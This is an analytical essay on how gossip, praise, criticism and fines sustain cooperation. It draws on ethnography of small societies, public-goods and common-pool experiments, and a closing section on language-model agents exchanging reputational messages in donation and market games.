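Much of the appeal of strong reciprocity comes from experiments in which players pay to fine free riders. In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala argued that these experiments are a poor guide to life in small societies. Ethnographers of such societies describe gossip, ostracism and action by the whole group, which require little of each participant, but seldom describe individuals who make a real sacrifice to punish free riders. He cited, for example, Wiessner's observation that the Ju/'hoansi ignored shirkers more often than they scolded them.

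If Guala is right, small communities largely avoid the second-order free-rider problem by choosing sanctions that take little effort or risk to impose. Several critics replied that he had counted only the immediate burdens. A man whom the village shuns may start to steal, and then everyone has to guard their stores. The village may also lose a good fighter or a useful go-between, even if he was bad at sharing food. Students in a group project are often reluctant even to tell the professor about a member who does nothing, which would be puzzling if punishing someone took so little effort or risk.

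Another reply was that the risk of punishing depends on who does it. Among the Tsimane, who farm in lowland Bolivia, men in the top tenth for support from allies arbitrated 66 per cent of the conflicts that went to a third party. Retaliating against such men is risky, so they can judge others more safely. By contrast, a low-status man with few allies quarrelled with his neighbour over land and with his son-in-law, and decided to leave the village for a few months. The day after he left, the neighbour harvested his field and the son-in-law burned down his house, neither expecting any consequences.

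Evidence from the Ju/'hoansi partly supports both sides. Guala is right that people rarely went out of their way to punish the lazy. But if harsh words count as punishment, then punishment was an everyday event, and the critics suffered for it in about one group case in eleven. Much of the disagreement is about whether a rebuke places a small or large burden on the critic when it usually does them no harm but occasionally ends in a brawl. The risk of a brawl may well matter more to someone deciding whether to speak than the fact that most rebukes end calmly.

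Wiessner has since become more sceptical. In *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* (2020), she wrote that gossip among the Ju/'hoansi had brought only limited change, perhaps because competition and jealousy motivated about 30 per cent of it. In 2005 she had attributed 6 per cent of criticism to pure jealousy. The two figures may use different definitions, since a complaint can be partly motivated by jealousy and still be fair, but the higher one gives listeners more reason to discount what they hear.

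The later paper concerns the Enga, who grow sweet potatoes and raise pigs in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Between 2008 and 2019 she observed 333 cases in village courts, where local magistrates hear both sides in the open before a crowd of 30 to more than 200 people. The courts aim to compensate the victim and bring the offender back into the community. The magistrates did not call the police or recommend prison in any of the cases.

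The crowd loudly shamed the offender in only 35 of the 311 cases that Wiessner analysed in detail, or 11 per cent. Most of these involved marriage, often an outrageous case of adultery. Usually people listened quietly or offered support. In 17 cases someone in the crowd put down money on the spot to help settle the matter. One leader gave 160 kina, about $50, on behalf of a young man who had neglected his family for drink and marijuana, and told him that he had also lost his own father early.

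Wiessner separates compensation from punishment because compensation is meant to repair the harm. It still costs the offender money, so criticism in these courts had a material consequence. The community also decided how large that consequence would be, because relatives and neighbours usually helped to pay. In 27 of the 42 cases Wiessner followed up, the victim received more than the court had ordered. In three cases nobody helped, because the offender was stingy, uncooperative or had offended before. People who received help knew they would get less next time if they did not change.

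The Enga dealt with free riding between individuals much as the Ju/'hoansi did, by being generous to those who helped them and no longer helping those who did not. Neither group seems to have relied on words alone to maintain sharing, and both often dealt with laziness without saying anything.

### Talk and fines together

We cannot separate the effect of criticism from the effect of withholding help by observing villages, because villagers can do both. An experimenter can remove either option and test the other alone.

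*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) takes its title from Thomas Hobbes, who held that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom and colleagues used a common-pool game, in which players harvest from a shared stock that suffers if they take too much, as with a fishery or a groundwater basin. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not fine one another. Others could fine one another repeatedly but could not talk. A third set talked once and could then fine one another repeatedly. Ostrom and colleagues argue that self-governance is possible, whereas political theorists often assumed that only an outside authority could make people keep such agreements.

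In their last arrangement, the players themselves can impose material sanctions, so they can agree on when to use them. But besides criticising one another, players who are making an agreement also work out the best plan, make promises and get to know one another. If talk succeeds in such a game, criticism may have contributed little.

*Combining Monetary and Social Sanctions to Promote Cooperation* (Noussair and Tucker, 2005) studied disapproval but not praise. It compared groups that could express disapproval, groups that could impose fines and groups that could do both. Groups with both sanctions had higher contributions and overall welfare than groups with only one. Noussair and Tucker suggest that people benefit from having sanctions of different severity.

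This result suggests that disapproval is more than a weak substitute for a fine, because players who could already fine one another still gained from it. Disapproval may have served as a warning, as mockery did among the Ju/'hoansi, and saved both sides the expense of a fine. Players may also have used it for offences too small to be worth a fine, or simply disliked receiving it. We would expect higher contributions and welfare in all these cases.

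### An unhappy face and a government inspector

Most such experiments use students, who will probably never depend on one another for food. For *Does Government Regulation Complement Existing Community Efforts to Support Cooperation?*, Lopez, Murphy and colleagues went to the Pacific coast of Colombia, where people gather a mollusc called piangua from the mangroves. In 2003 one community there agreed to stop gathering piangua for three months each year, and it enforced the ban through what its members called social control.

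In 2005, 240 people from the region, mostly women who harvested piangua, played a public goods game in groups of five. The experimenters described contributing as putting effort into cleaning the mangroves. Each player had 25 tokens, and each token put into the common project paid 0.4 tokens to everyone in the group. Players earned slightly more than a day's wage on average, so the stakes were higher than in many laboratory games.

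In the first ten rounds, a player could pay three tokens to sanction one other person, and neither learned who the other was. In half the groups the target lost five tokens, while in the other half the target only received a picture of an unhappy face. Players contributed an average of 16.0 tokens with fines and 14.9 with faces, and contributions rose over the ten rounds in both kinds of group. Earnings were nearly the same, at 39.4 and 39.3 tokens, because the fines cancelled out the gains from higher contributions. Without groups that had no sanctions, the effect of the faces on contributions can't be measured, but they did almost as well as fines of five tokens.

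In the next ten rounds, Lopez and colleagues simulated government regulation by requiring every player to contribute all 25 tokens and inspecting one of the five players at random each round. Players caught withholding tokens paid a fine of one token per token withheld in some groups and four in others. Withholding a token gained a player 0.6 tokens. With a one-in-five chance of inspection, the expected fine per token withheld was 0.2 tokens in the lenient groups and 0.8 in the strict ones. A player who cared only about average earnings would therefore have ignored the lenient fine and contributed everything under the strict one.

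Contributions rose in all eight versions of the experiment, including those that combined unhappy faces with the lenient fine. Average contributions fell below 20 tokens only in the version where players could send faces after the lenient inspection. Players also sanctioned one another less often in seven of the eight versions. Lopez and colleagues conclude that government enforcement and community enforcement support each other.

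A fine too small to deter anyone by itself seems to have made disapproval work better, but the fine may not be the only reason. The government also told everyone how much to contribute, which would matter if criticism works by stating the norm. The inspections were also public, so the other four players learned who had been checked and how much that person had given. Until then, players had been identified only by a letter on a board, and nobody knew who gave what. Someone who felt safe being anonymous might well contribute more to avoid being exposed in front of her neighbours, so the inspections may have added more to the shame of contributing too little than to its financial cost.

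The study also had no group in the same communities that faced inspections without sanctions from other players. Lopez and colleagues point to another region of Colombia, where government rules alone led to lower contributions. This supports their conclusion, though people in the two regions may differ in other ways.

### When fines are worth their cost

Fines can raise contributions and still leave the group poorer. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) studied which features of a game determine whether this happens. Earlier researchers had usually varied one feature at a time, but they varied 14 at once, including the number of players, the number of rounds, the price of a fine and whether players could chat. They tested 360 conditions with 7,100 participants, using pairs of games that were identical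 except that players could fine each other in only one.

To compare earnings across such different games, they used a scale on which 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody contributes everything. In the four-player game with 20 units each, these amounts are 20 and 32 units. In the first wave of 320 conditions, the ability to fine raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players held but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, equivalent to a fall from 28.5 to 27.6 units in the four-player game. In a second wave of 40 new conditions, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the evidence for the fall was borderline (p = 0.056).

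The effects of fines varied widely between settings around these averages. In the second wave, fines reduced earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict earnings with fines in the second. It explained about half the variation. They also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions, and none did better than the model.

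Whether players could communicate mattered most to the model's predictions. Scrambling the information about which games had a chat window increased the model's error by 60 per cent. Scrambling the next most important feature, whether players had to opt in to contributing or opt out, increased it by 18 per cent. Fines worked better where players could talk, and longer games made fines more worthwhile only where they could talk. How much a fine took from its target relative to what it cost the punisher, which many researchers had studied, made almost no difference to the predictions.

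Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talk lets a group agree on what it expects and whom to fine, so players waste fewer fines on revenge or on people who did nothing wrong. This fits a result from Valencia, where players who could tell one another how much to contribute used far fewer fines. But the chat in Alsobay and colleagues' study was open, and the study did not separate rebukes from plans, promises and jokes. It is therefore strong evidence that fines need talk to work, but only weak evidence about criticism. It also doesn't show that talk is ineffective without fines, because groups without fines already earned more on average than groups with them.

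### Replacing, announcing or saving fines

Whether words can do without material sanctions depends on whom they are meant to deter. Take the player who withholds all 20 units in the four-player game and gains 12. Suppose that the others first give him all 30 points of disapproval and then, if he persists, fine him 15 units with some probability *q*. Let δ again be the amount he would pay to avoid one point. He does better to contribute when

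30δ + 15*q* > 12.

If δ is above 0.4, he contributes even when *q* is 0, so no fine is needed. If δ is 0, the points matter to him only as a warning of a fine, and he will heed them only if he expects a fine more than 80 per cent of the time. If δ is 0.2, the disapproval is as bad as losing 6 units. That isn't enough to deter him by itself, but he now needs to expect a fine only a little more than 40 per cent of the time. Two sanctions that would each fail alone can therefore work together, which may be what happened with Noussair and Tucker's players and, if the fines mattered at all, with the piangua gatherers.

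A group whose members have different values of δ would save a lot by criticising defectors before fining them. Suppose a fine costs the punisher 5 units and the target 15, and six out of ten defectors reform after a warning. Fining the other four would cost the group 80 units, compared with 200 for fining all ten at once. The saving would shrink if the group gave up fines altogether. Players who had reformed only to avoid a fine would learn that none was coming, and the conditional cooperators would then see them defect.

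I would put the Ju/'hoansi somewhere in the middle of this range. When they criticized someone, they were mostly giving notice that the person would lose help, but occasionally the criticism was enough and they didn't need to withdraw help.

The man who slaughtered his cow stayed in the camp, so his neighbours still had a cattle owner among them. If they had stopped giving him meat without saying why, as the hunters did with people they were too wary to scold, he might have had to guess what he had done wrong.

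## Praise compared with criticism, and what each costs the speaker

Anna's housemates could also have tried praise. If they had thanked everyone who paid for the oil, Anna would have noticed that nobody thanked her, and no one would have had to call her selfish. But they would have had to thank three people every month, whereas a rebuke is necessary only when somebody fails to pay.

### How many remarks each one takes

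In a group of ten with one defector, it takes one remark to criticise every defector and nine to praise every cooperator. If the defector reforms, the group needs no criticism but has ten people to praise. With nine defectors, it would take nine remarks to criticise them all and one to praise the remaining cooperator.

The threat of criticism therefore burdens the speaker least when it works. If each of the ten fails to contribute one month in twenty, the group will have to deliver about one rebuke every two months, compared with 19 thank-yous if it relies on praise.

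The number of rebukes needed understates how hard it is to criticize nine defectors. The one contributor would probably have to deliver all nine herself, and each defector would hear only one critic. In Masclet and colleagues' experiment, players tended to contribute more only after at least two people had disapproved of them. But the defectors have good reason to thank the contributor, since they benefit from what she gives and would like her to continue. A group might therefore do best to use praise to get cooperation started and the threat of criticism to keep it going.

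Praise becomes less informative as more people receive it. If a group thanks one person in ten, that person learns that they did something unusual. If it thanks nine, each of them learns little, but the tenth learns a good deal from being left out. Routine praise may therefore work mainly as criticism of whoever doesn't get it, which makes it hard to test the effect of praise separately from that of criticism.

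### Approval points and disapproval points

The Strasbourg experiment by Lefebvre and Stenger compared free disapproval and approval points with fines and bonuses of one token per point, for which the sender paid a quarter of a token. Players could give points only in the first 15 rounds. Each of the five conditions had ten groups, which contributed these average amounts out of 20 tokens:

| | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–20, after the points ended | Rounds 26–30 |
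|---|---|---|---|
| No points | 7.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Disapproval | 12.9 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Approval | 15.1 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| Fines | 15.1 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| Bonuses | 12.8 | 9.8 | 4.7 |

Approval did better than disapproval (p = 0.025) and as well as fines, without the expense of fining anyone. While players could still give points, the gap between approval and disapproval was widest in rounds 11 to 15, when contributions were 14.6 tokens with approval and 11.4 with disapproval.

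A player who contributes nothing can expect almost no points in an approval group and many in a disapproval group, so in both he learns roughly what the others think of him. If the points worked only by giving him that information, the two conditions should have done about equally well. The approval groups did better, which is some evidence that tone has an effect of its own and that the friendlier tone works better.

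The effect of approval also seemed to last longer. Players who had received a lot of approval tended to contribute more after the points ended, which Lefebvre and Stenger call delayed reciprocity. But a fresh start could explain much of this. In rounds 16 to 20, the groups that had used approval contributed about as much as groups without points did in their first five rounds (11.2 and 9.9 tokens, a difference that could be due to chance).

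Other experiments have found the opposite. Dugar (2010), in *Nonmonetary sanctions and rewards in an experimental coordination game*, found that disapproval ratings helped groups reach the best outcome for everyone, while approval ratings led them towards the worst. But his players faced a different problem, because everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort in the group. Suppose nine people work hard and one does not. All ten get the poor result, and thanking the nine does not change it. They will soon stop working hard for no benefit. A rebuke at least goes to the person whose low effort is holding the others back.

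That explanation doesn't cover Dugar's *Non-monetary incentives and opportunistic behavior* (2013), which used an ordinary public goods game. According to Faillo, Grieco and Zarri's *Peer Approval Concerns Promote Cooperation in Public Goods Experiments*, disapproval in that game again seemed to deter free riding better than approval did. By contrast, Peeters and Vorsatz's *Immaterial rewards and sanctions in a voluntary contribution experiment* (2013) found that approval raised contributions more than disapproval, but only in groups that stayed together, and even there the effect could have been due to chance. An earlier version of the paper (2009) concluded that players seemed to enjoy approval for its own sake but were insensitive to disapproval.

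All these players sent ratings. Faillo and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by Kumakawa in which players could write whatever they liked to one another after seeing the contributions. The opportunity to praise or blame did not sustain cooperation by itself, but players who were blamed contributed substantially more in the next round, while praise seemed to have no effect. However, a player who has earned praise has usually contributed a lot already, so he has little room to contribute more. Praise may have kept him from contributing less, which would not show up as an increase.

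It is therefore too early to say that criticism is generally stronger than praise. Criticism has a clear advantage where one person who does too little can spoil the result for everyone. Where every contribution helps, the best-documented comparison favours praise, but the results of the others differ.

### Awards

*Social Approval, Competition, and Cooperation* tested whether praise is more effective when it is scarce, as when a group praises only its best member. In a ten-round public goods game, players gave one another approval points and, in some groups, learned who had received the most. People competing for approval valued it highly only when the winners earned visible rewards. Announcing the winner did not help, with or without a gold star on the screen. A mug with the organisation's logo, which people could get only by taking part, worked about as well as a larger sum in cash, but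 an ice cream of the same value as the mug did not. Perhaps people wanted something lasting to show others. Scarcity alone did not make praise effective, and the mug added a material reward to the words.

An experiment on Wikipedia provides better evidence about praise alone. Wikipedia's editors work without pay, and they can thank one another with a "barnstar", a picture of a star posted on the recipient's page. In 2012 the sociologists Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt reported that they had given barnstars to editors chosen at random from the most productive one per cent. Those editors went on to do 60 per cent more work than similar editors who had not received one. They were also six times as likely to receive further barnstars from other people, so the later praise may have caused part of the increase.

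The economist Jana Gallus reported in 2017 on awards for about 4,000 newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia. An award raised the share of newcomers who were still editing a month later by about a fifth, and some of the effect lasted for a year. The awards had no cash value, and most recipients edited under pseudonyms, so they had little reason to expect the awards to help their careers or social lives.

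Neither experiment compared awards with criticism, but criticism seems unlikely to do the same job. Nearly everyone who reads Wikipedia contributes nothing to it, so the situation is like the group of ten with nine defectors, but far larger, and nobody could scold all those readers. Praise can reach the few who do contribute, and it keeps them working, but there was little evidence in either experiment that it turns readers into editors.

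### A fee of one token

Much of the interest in verbal sanctions comes from the idea that they cost the speaker nothing. If so, nobody would have a reason to leave criticism to others, and the second-order free-rider problem would disappear. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* cites Wiessner in calling verbal punishment cost-free, although she lists several risks to Ju/'hoan critics.

Faillo and colleagues tested how charging players to rate one another affects contributions. They had 224 students in Trento play 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 14 groups in each condition. Players rated one another's contributions from zero ("not positive at all") to ten ("totally positive"). They contributed an average of 5.63 tokens out of 20 without ratings, 10.03 with free ratings that only the recipient saw (p = 0.059), and 10.96 with free ratings that the whole group saw (p = 0.006). In the last condition,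 players had to pay one token for each person they rated, whatever rating they gave. Most soon stopped rating anyone, and contributions averaged 5.28 tokens, no higher than without ratings.

A fee of one token out of twenty was thus enough to end the effect. Each player may have left the rating to the others, but the fee may also have been too high relative to the gain. An increase in average contributions from 5.63 to 10.03 tokens raises a player's average earnings by 0.6 × 4.4, or about 2.6 tokens a round, while rating all three of the others would have cost him 3 tokens. If everyone had rated everyone, the group would have been poorer than without ratings. It could have gained only if each player had rated no more than two of the others and those ratings had worked nearly as well.

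The fee also made rating optional, whereas players in the free conditions had to rate everyone. Faillo and colleagues did not test ratings that were free but optional, so the option to stay silent may explain part of the collapse. Outside the laboratory, though, people nearly always have that option.

### Paying to say something

People sometimes give up money to show that they are angry. In the ultimatum game, responders who reject an unfair offer lose their own share too. Xiao and Houser (2005) tested how far the wish to express anger explains these rejections by letting some responders write to the proposer while deciding. These responders rejected unfair offers significantly less often than those who could not write. Evidently, some people who would have given up money to express their displeasure kept it when they could write instead.

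This supports the idea that Luke might report Max simply because he is annoyed. The Trento players may have been less angry, or they may have found a number from zero to ten a poor way to vent their anger, especially if they had to pay for a new one every round.

The effect Xiao and Houser found usually benefits the group, because a written complaint destroys no money. But a proposer who makes a mean offer is better off when the responder only complains instead of rejecting it. If he doesn't mind complaints, the chance to write has replaced a sanction that would have worked on him with one that doesn't.

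### When the target answers back

In 2008 the economist Nikos Nikiforakis published a public goods experiment in which players could fine free riders, and the free riders could fine them back. The free riders retaliated against about a quarter of the fines. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups in which nobody could punish.

People can retaliate against criticism as well as against fines. Suppose Ben gives Anna ten points of disapproval, and there is a one-in-four chance that she gives him ten in return. Let δ again be the amount a player would pay to avoid one point. If Ben's δ is 0.5, he can expect to lose 0.25 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.25 units by criticising her, which is more than the fee that silenced most of the players in Trento.

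Criticism deters defection only to the extent that people in a group mind disapproval, but the more they mind it, the more critics have to lose when their targets answer back. This makes it harder to claim that words are both effective and without risk to the speaker wherever the target knows who is speaking. In a group where some people mind disapproval more than others, those who care least about being criticised find it easiest to criticise, and they may include the worst free riders.

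Most experiments on disapproval avoid this difficulty by keeping the critic anonymous. In Strasbourg, for example, players learned how many points they had received but not who had given them. This is a sensible way to test whether disapproval affects its target, but it removes the main reason people outside the laboratory keep quiet. The results therefore probably overstate how much criticism a real group can expect.

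Praise carries less risk, since hardly anyone retaliates against a compliment, but it also has a weakness. *The Double Edge of Counter-Sanctions* describes how people who know which peer rewarded them may return the reward, whether or not that peer has contributed to the common good. If Ben praises Carla's cooking and she praises his guitar playing, each enjoys the praise and has a reason to overlook it when the other forgets to pay for the oil.

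### Confronting, gossiping or staying silent

People reduce the risk of criticizing others by choosing when and how to do it. In the study of daily life by Molho, Tybur and colleagues, people with less power tended to gossip. Gossip is safer for someone the offender could harm. It also informs people who might withhold help from the offender, but the offender may never learn what he did wrong.

Staying silent can be even safer, particularly among strangers, who are unlikely to gain from improving one another's behaviour. In a field experiment that Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach published in 2014, people watched someone break a norm in public. Some confronted the violator, but less often when they could refuse to help him instead. Other strangers did not reward those who spoke up. As with the Ju/'hoan hunters, withholding help may have been the safer response.

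People who speak up can make it safer by doing so together. Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-societal variation in norm enforcement systems*, review a study in which students in eight countries consistently rated punishment by a group as more appropriate than punishment by an individual. They suggest that people who punish alone may get a reputation for aggression because observers can't rule out a selfish motive, while punishing on behalf of a group looks less self-interested. So if Carla joins Ben, Anna may take the complaint more seriously, and the rest of the street is less likely to think Ben is a bully. Molho and colleagues also report that people in the 57 countries surveyed by Eriksson and colleagues thought it more appropriate to do nothing about a minor violation than about a serious one. Many people who let a small offence pass may therefore be following a norm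 rather than leaving the work to others.

The sanctions people use also vary with how they live. Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, coded ethnographic reports of adultery, rape, cowardice in war and violations of food and religious rules in 131 largely non-industrial societies. Punishment through reputation was more common in egalitarian societies and in those that did not store food, while material punishment was associated with storing food.

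This makes sense because a man without a granary has little to pay a fine with but will need other people's food next week, so he has good reason to avoid their contempt. In an egalitarian society, he is also less likely to be powerful enough to retaliate against his critics. The threat of ridicule can enforce a rule even where people see no other reason for it. One ethnography that Garfield and colleagues quote describes how the Comanche avoided marrying relatives. According to an informant, they knew of no harm in it but "didn't want the people to make fun of them".

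### False and malicious criticism

If Ben can criticise Anna with little effort or risk, he can also do so falsely. He may envy her, want her room, or want to distract attention from his own unpaid share. Wiessner came to think that such motives lay behind much Ju/'hoan gossip. People may even criticise someone for contributing. If Anna pays extra for the oil every month, her housemates look stingy by comparison and may find it easier to call her a show-off than to match her.

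Experiments with fines confirm that people punish cooperators. Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues describe an experiment by Herrmann and colleagues in 16 populations. Players in all of them spent similar amounts on punishing low contributors, but the populations differed widely in how much they punished high contributors. Masclet and colleagues found no reliable sign of such spite with costless points, but their players could see one another's contributions. Gossip gives a malicious speaker more power, because he can get others to withhold help from someone who has done nothing wrong.

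One remedy for spiteful criticism is to require several people to agree before anyone is criticised. Suppose that each of three housemates, deciding independently, would criticise a real defector with a probability of 0.7 and an innocent person, out of spite, with a probability of 0.1. If any one of them can act alone, the defector faces criticism 97 per cent of the time and the innocent person 27 per cent. If two must agree, the figures fall to 78 and 3 per cent. If all three must agree, they fall to 34 and 0.1 per cent. A majority rule would thus protect the innocent with a fairly modest reduction in criticism of defectors.

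Requiring people to agree on a sanction may make it less effective in practice. Van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues (2014), in *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game*, compared letting individuals, a majority or the whole group decide on sanctions. Contributions were highest when individuals could decide and lowest when the decision had to be unanimous, and groups often failed to agree on any sanction. The same was true of rewards. Requiring agreement also doesn't protect people from a motive that everyone else shares, such as resentment of someone who contributes more than the rest.

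Another reply is that listeners can check what they hear and punish slander. Suppose Ben gains 10 units if Carla believes a false complaint about Anna, and loses 30 if she finds out that he lied. He does better to tell the truth if Carla checks more than a quarter of the time, so she doesn't have to check everything. But if she loses 2 units by checking and would lose 20 by wrongly breaking with Anna, she gains from checking only when more than one complaint in ten is false. Once lies become rarer than that, she will stop checking, and Ben can lie safely again.

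Slander should therefore be rarest where checking is easy. If Carla lost 0.2 units by checking the oil account on her phone, she would have a reason to check even when only one complaint in fifty was false. Small communities have an advantage here because people often know the facts already. Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues note that researchers have argued that such communities can limit free riding through gossip, ridicule and ostracism, while larger ones may need stronger punishment because people are more anonymous. They add that the evidence for a link between community size and punishment is mixed.

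Ben must also have something to lose. If he is about to move out, or if Carla doesn't know who sent the complaint, she can't punish him for lying, so he would stay honest only if he were certain she would check. Keeping critics anonymous protects honest ones from retaliation, but it also protects slanderers. A housemate who collected complaints in confidence and compared them with the account could protect the honest critics and still catch the liars, but the others would then depend on him to be honest and to do the work.

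Even a careful listener can check only some of what a critic says. Carla can look at the account to see whether Anna is £50 short, but she can't check whether Anna is "selfish" or deserves the contempt in Ben's voice. If Anna has paid, Carla can dismiss a plain report that she hasn't, but an insult or a contemptuous tone may still leave Carla with a vague sense that something is wrong with Anna.

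## Do praise and criticism sustain cooperation among language-model agents?

The language-model agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* played the donation game, in which a donor gives up 1 unit so that the recipient gains 5. No pair met twice, so a donor knew only what other agents had written about a recipient's past conduct. Donors had no record to check those reports against, whereas Carla can look at the oil account when Ben says that Anna is £50 short.

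### Two modules and five tones

Each agent has an action module, which decides whether to give, and a gossip module, which writes a public message about what a donor has just done. Both modules prompt a language model with the rules, the agent's past encounters and a log of all messages so far. The model also writes a short reflection on which choice would earn the agent the most, and the agent keeps these reflections in memory for later rounds.

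The experimenters told the agents to care only about their own long-term payoffs and did not tell them to cooperate or track reputations. But they told donors that the recipient would publish a message every future agent could read, and they told recipients that the message might affect how others treated the donor. These instructions nearly explain indirect reciprocity, so the experiment mainly tests whether agents act on the idea once they have it.

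The recipient chooses one of five tones and writes a message of up to 150 words. Praise expresses gratitude, a neutral message states what happened, mockery uses sarcasm, complaint expresses mild disappointment, and criticism gives a harsh negative judgement. In one mocking message, the recipient suggests that a donor who kept everything may be building a secret stash. The message is a verbal sanction, and any later refusal to help the agent it describes is a material sanction.

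The experimenters tested eight models in groups of nine agents, using five random seeds for each model. They classed four as chat models and four as reasoning models, which are meant to work through a problem before answering. All eight date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### What the messages changed

The table shows the percentage of encounters in which the donor gave. γ is the weight an agent puts on each round relative to the one before it. In the first four columns, the experimenters told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely. In the first and last columns, γ was 0.99.

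| | No messages | Messages, γ = 0.99 | Messages, γ = 0.5 | Messages, γ = 0.1 | Messages, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 65 | 52 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| *Chat models* | | | | | |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
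| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 90 | 27 | 0 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 1 | 24 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 62 | 50 | 0 |

Without messages, six of the eight models never gave anything. With messages and a γ of 0.99, every model gave in at least 60 per cent of encounters. The difference is hard to attribute to anything but the messages, since the action modules were otherwise the same.

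Where the average falls in the middle of the range, groups probably differed widely. Gemini's average of 60 per cent has a standard error of 22 points. If three of its five groups had given every time and the other two never, the average would also be 60 per cent and the standard error about 24 points. In theory, groups can go to either extreme, because universal refusal remains an equilibrium even when agents can report on one another.

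Small changes to the instructions also had large effects on several models' cooperation. In the main runs, the experimenters explained to the agents how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. When they left this out, Gemini's cooperation rose from 60 to 91 per cent and LLaMA's fell from 94 to 58. When they removed the written reflections instead, Gemini's cooperation rose to 98 per cent, while Kimi and Qwen never gave, although they could still read every message. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini stayed at 97 per cent or above in both cases. The results for these two models are therefore solid, but the ranking of the others deserves little weight.

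Messages also helped in other games, though less consistently. When both partners chose at the same time whether to give, as in a prisoner's dilemma, messages raised cooperation from 0 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek Reasoner but only from 0 to 17 per cent for LLaMA. GPT-4o Mini already cooperated 91 per cent of the time without them.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also describes a market with six sellers and six buyers, where the messages were buyers' reviews. A seller earned 1 unit more by supplying low quality, whatever the buyer ordered. With reviews, DeepSeek Reasoner's sellers supplied high quality 99 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent without them, and its buyers ordered the more expensive customised product 95 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent. Kimi's sellers also supplied high quality 99 per cent of the time with reviews, but its buyers ordered the customised product only 38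 per cent of the time. Kimi's sellers earned an average of 0.76 units a round, compared with 1.05 without reviews, though the difference could be due to chance. It seems that the prospect of bad reviews kept them honest, but good reviews did not bring in enough business to reward them.

### How long the games lasted

Each agent in the donation game played only eight rounds, four of them as donor. The 36 rounds in the game's description are the encounters across the whole group, since nine agents form 36 pairs and each pair met once.

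The published scores confirm this. An agent's image score is the number of times it gave minus the number of times it refused, and agents that always gave scored exactly 4. Receiving four gifts and making four is worth 4 × 5 − 4 × 1 = 16 units before discounting, and the reported figure after discounting is 15.44. If each agent had played 36 rounds, it would have earned several times as much.

The game stopped after eight rounds, even for agents who believed it would never end. They were responding to the future the experimenters had described and had little time to learn from experience. An agent that refused to give on its first turn as donor had only three more turns to start giving. Eight rounds are also too few to show whether cooperation would last, since disapproval points took more than five rounds to become less effective than fines among Masclet and colleagues' students.

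### Do the agents respond to consequences?

If words deter only through their consequences, donors in this game should give when γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here, and refuse when it is lower. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini followed this pattern almost exactly, giving most of the time when γ was 0.99 or 0.5 and almost never when it was 0.1 or when they knew which round was the last.

The reflections show that at least some agents made the calculation. With γ at 0.5, a DeepSeek Reasoner donor put the value of cooperating at about 2 and the value of defecting at about −0.333. The first number is the value of the whole stream of payoffs, (2.5 − 1)/0.75. The second appears to be the value of refusing once and then continuing to give while receiving nothing:

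−(0.5² + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁶ + …) = −0.25/0.75 ≈ −0.333.

A donor in that position would do better to stop giving too, which would bring it 0. The agent therefore exaggerated the loss from defecting, but giving was still the better choice.

The other models fit the theory less well. GPT-4o Mini gave nearly every time, regardless of γ and even when the last round was known. Kimi and Gemini gave about half the time when γ was 0.1, though they should have refused. LLaMA almost stopped giving when γ was 0.5, though giving would have benefited it. For these models, the messages must have worked partly in some other way, or the agents must have misjudged the consequences of their choices.

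For DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini, the evidence clearly favours material consequences over a dislike of criticism as the motive for giving. An agent that disliked criticism would have had a reason to give even in a known last round. But the experimenters had told the agents to care only about their payoffs, so a dislike of criticism would have gone against their instructions.

The models may also have recognised the game. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues warn in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* that when researchers state the payoffs openly, a model may retrieve a strategy from its training data instead of working one out. The donation game and its threshold appear in many published papers, and the instructions in the main runs named the kind of equilibrium to look for. A model that recalled the published answer would produce the same results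 as one that reasoned its way to it. Both would respond to criticism because of its consequences, but the model relying on recall might fail in a situation less like the published examples.

### Praise for givers, criticism for some defectors

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, recipients almost always praised a donor that gave (97.6 per cent of messages from chat models and 99.4 per cent from reasoning models). When a donor refused, reasoning models chose criticism, the harshest tone, 74.5 per cent of the time, while chat models chose the neutral tone 77.3 per cent of the time. The paper takes this difference to suggest that reasoning models use gossip more actively to deter defection.

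However, some models' agents had far more refusals to criticise than others. Each model's agents made 180 decisions as donors over the five groups. DeepSeek Reasoner's agents never refused, so their recipients had no refusals to criticise. Going by the cooperation rates, Kimi's agents refused about 49 times, Qwen's about 55 times and o4-mini's about 4 times. Nearly all the harsh criticism from reasoning models must therefore have come from Kimi and Qwen, in groups where cooperation had partly broken down. In the most cooperative groups, the prospect of criticism may have deterred refusals without anyone having to criticise, as a successful threat would.

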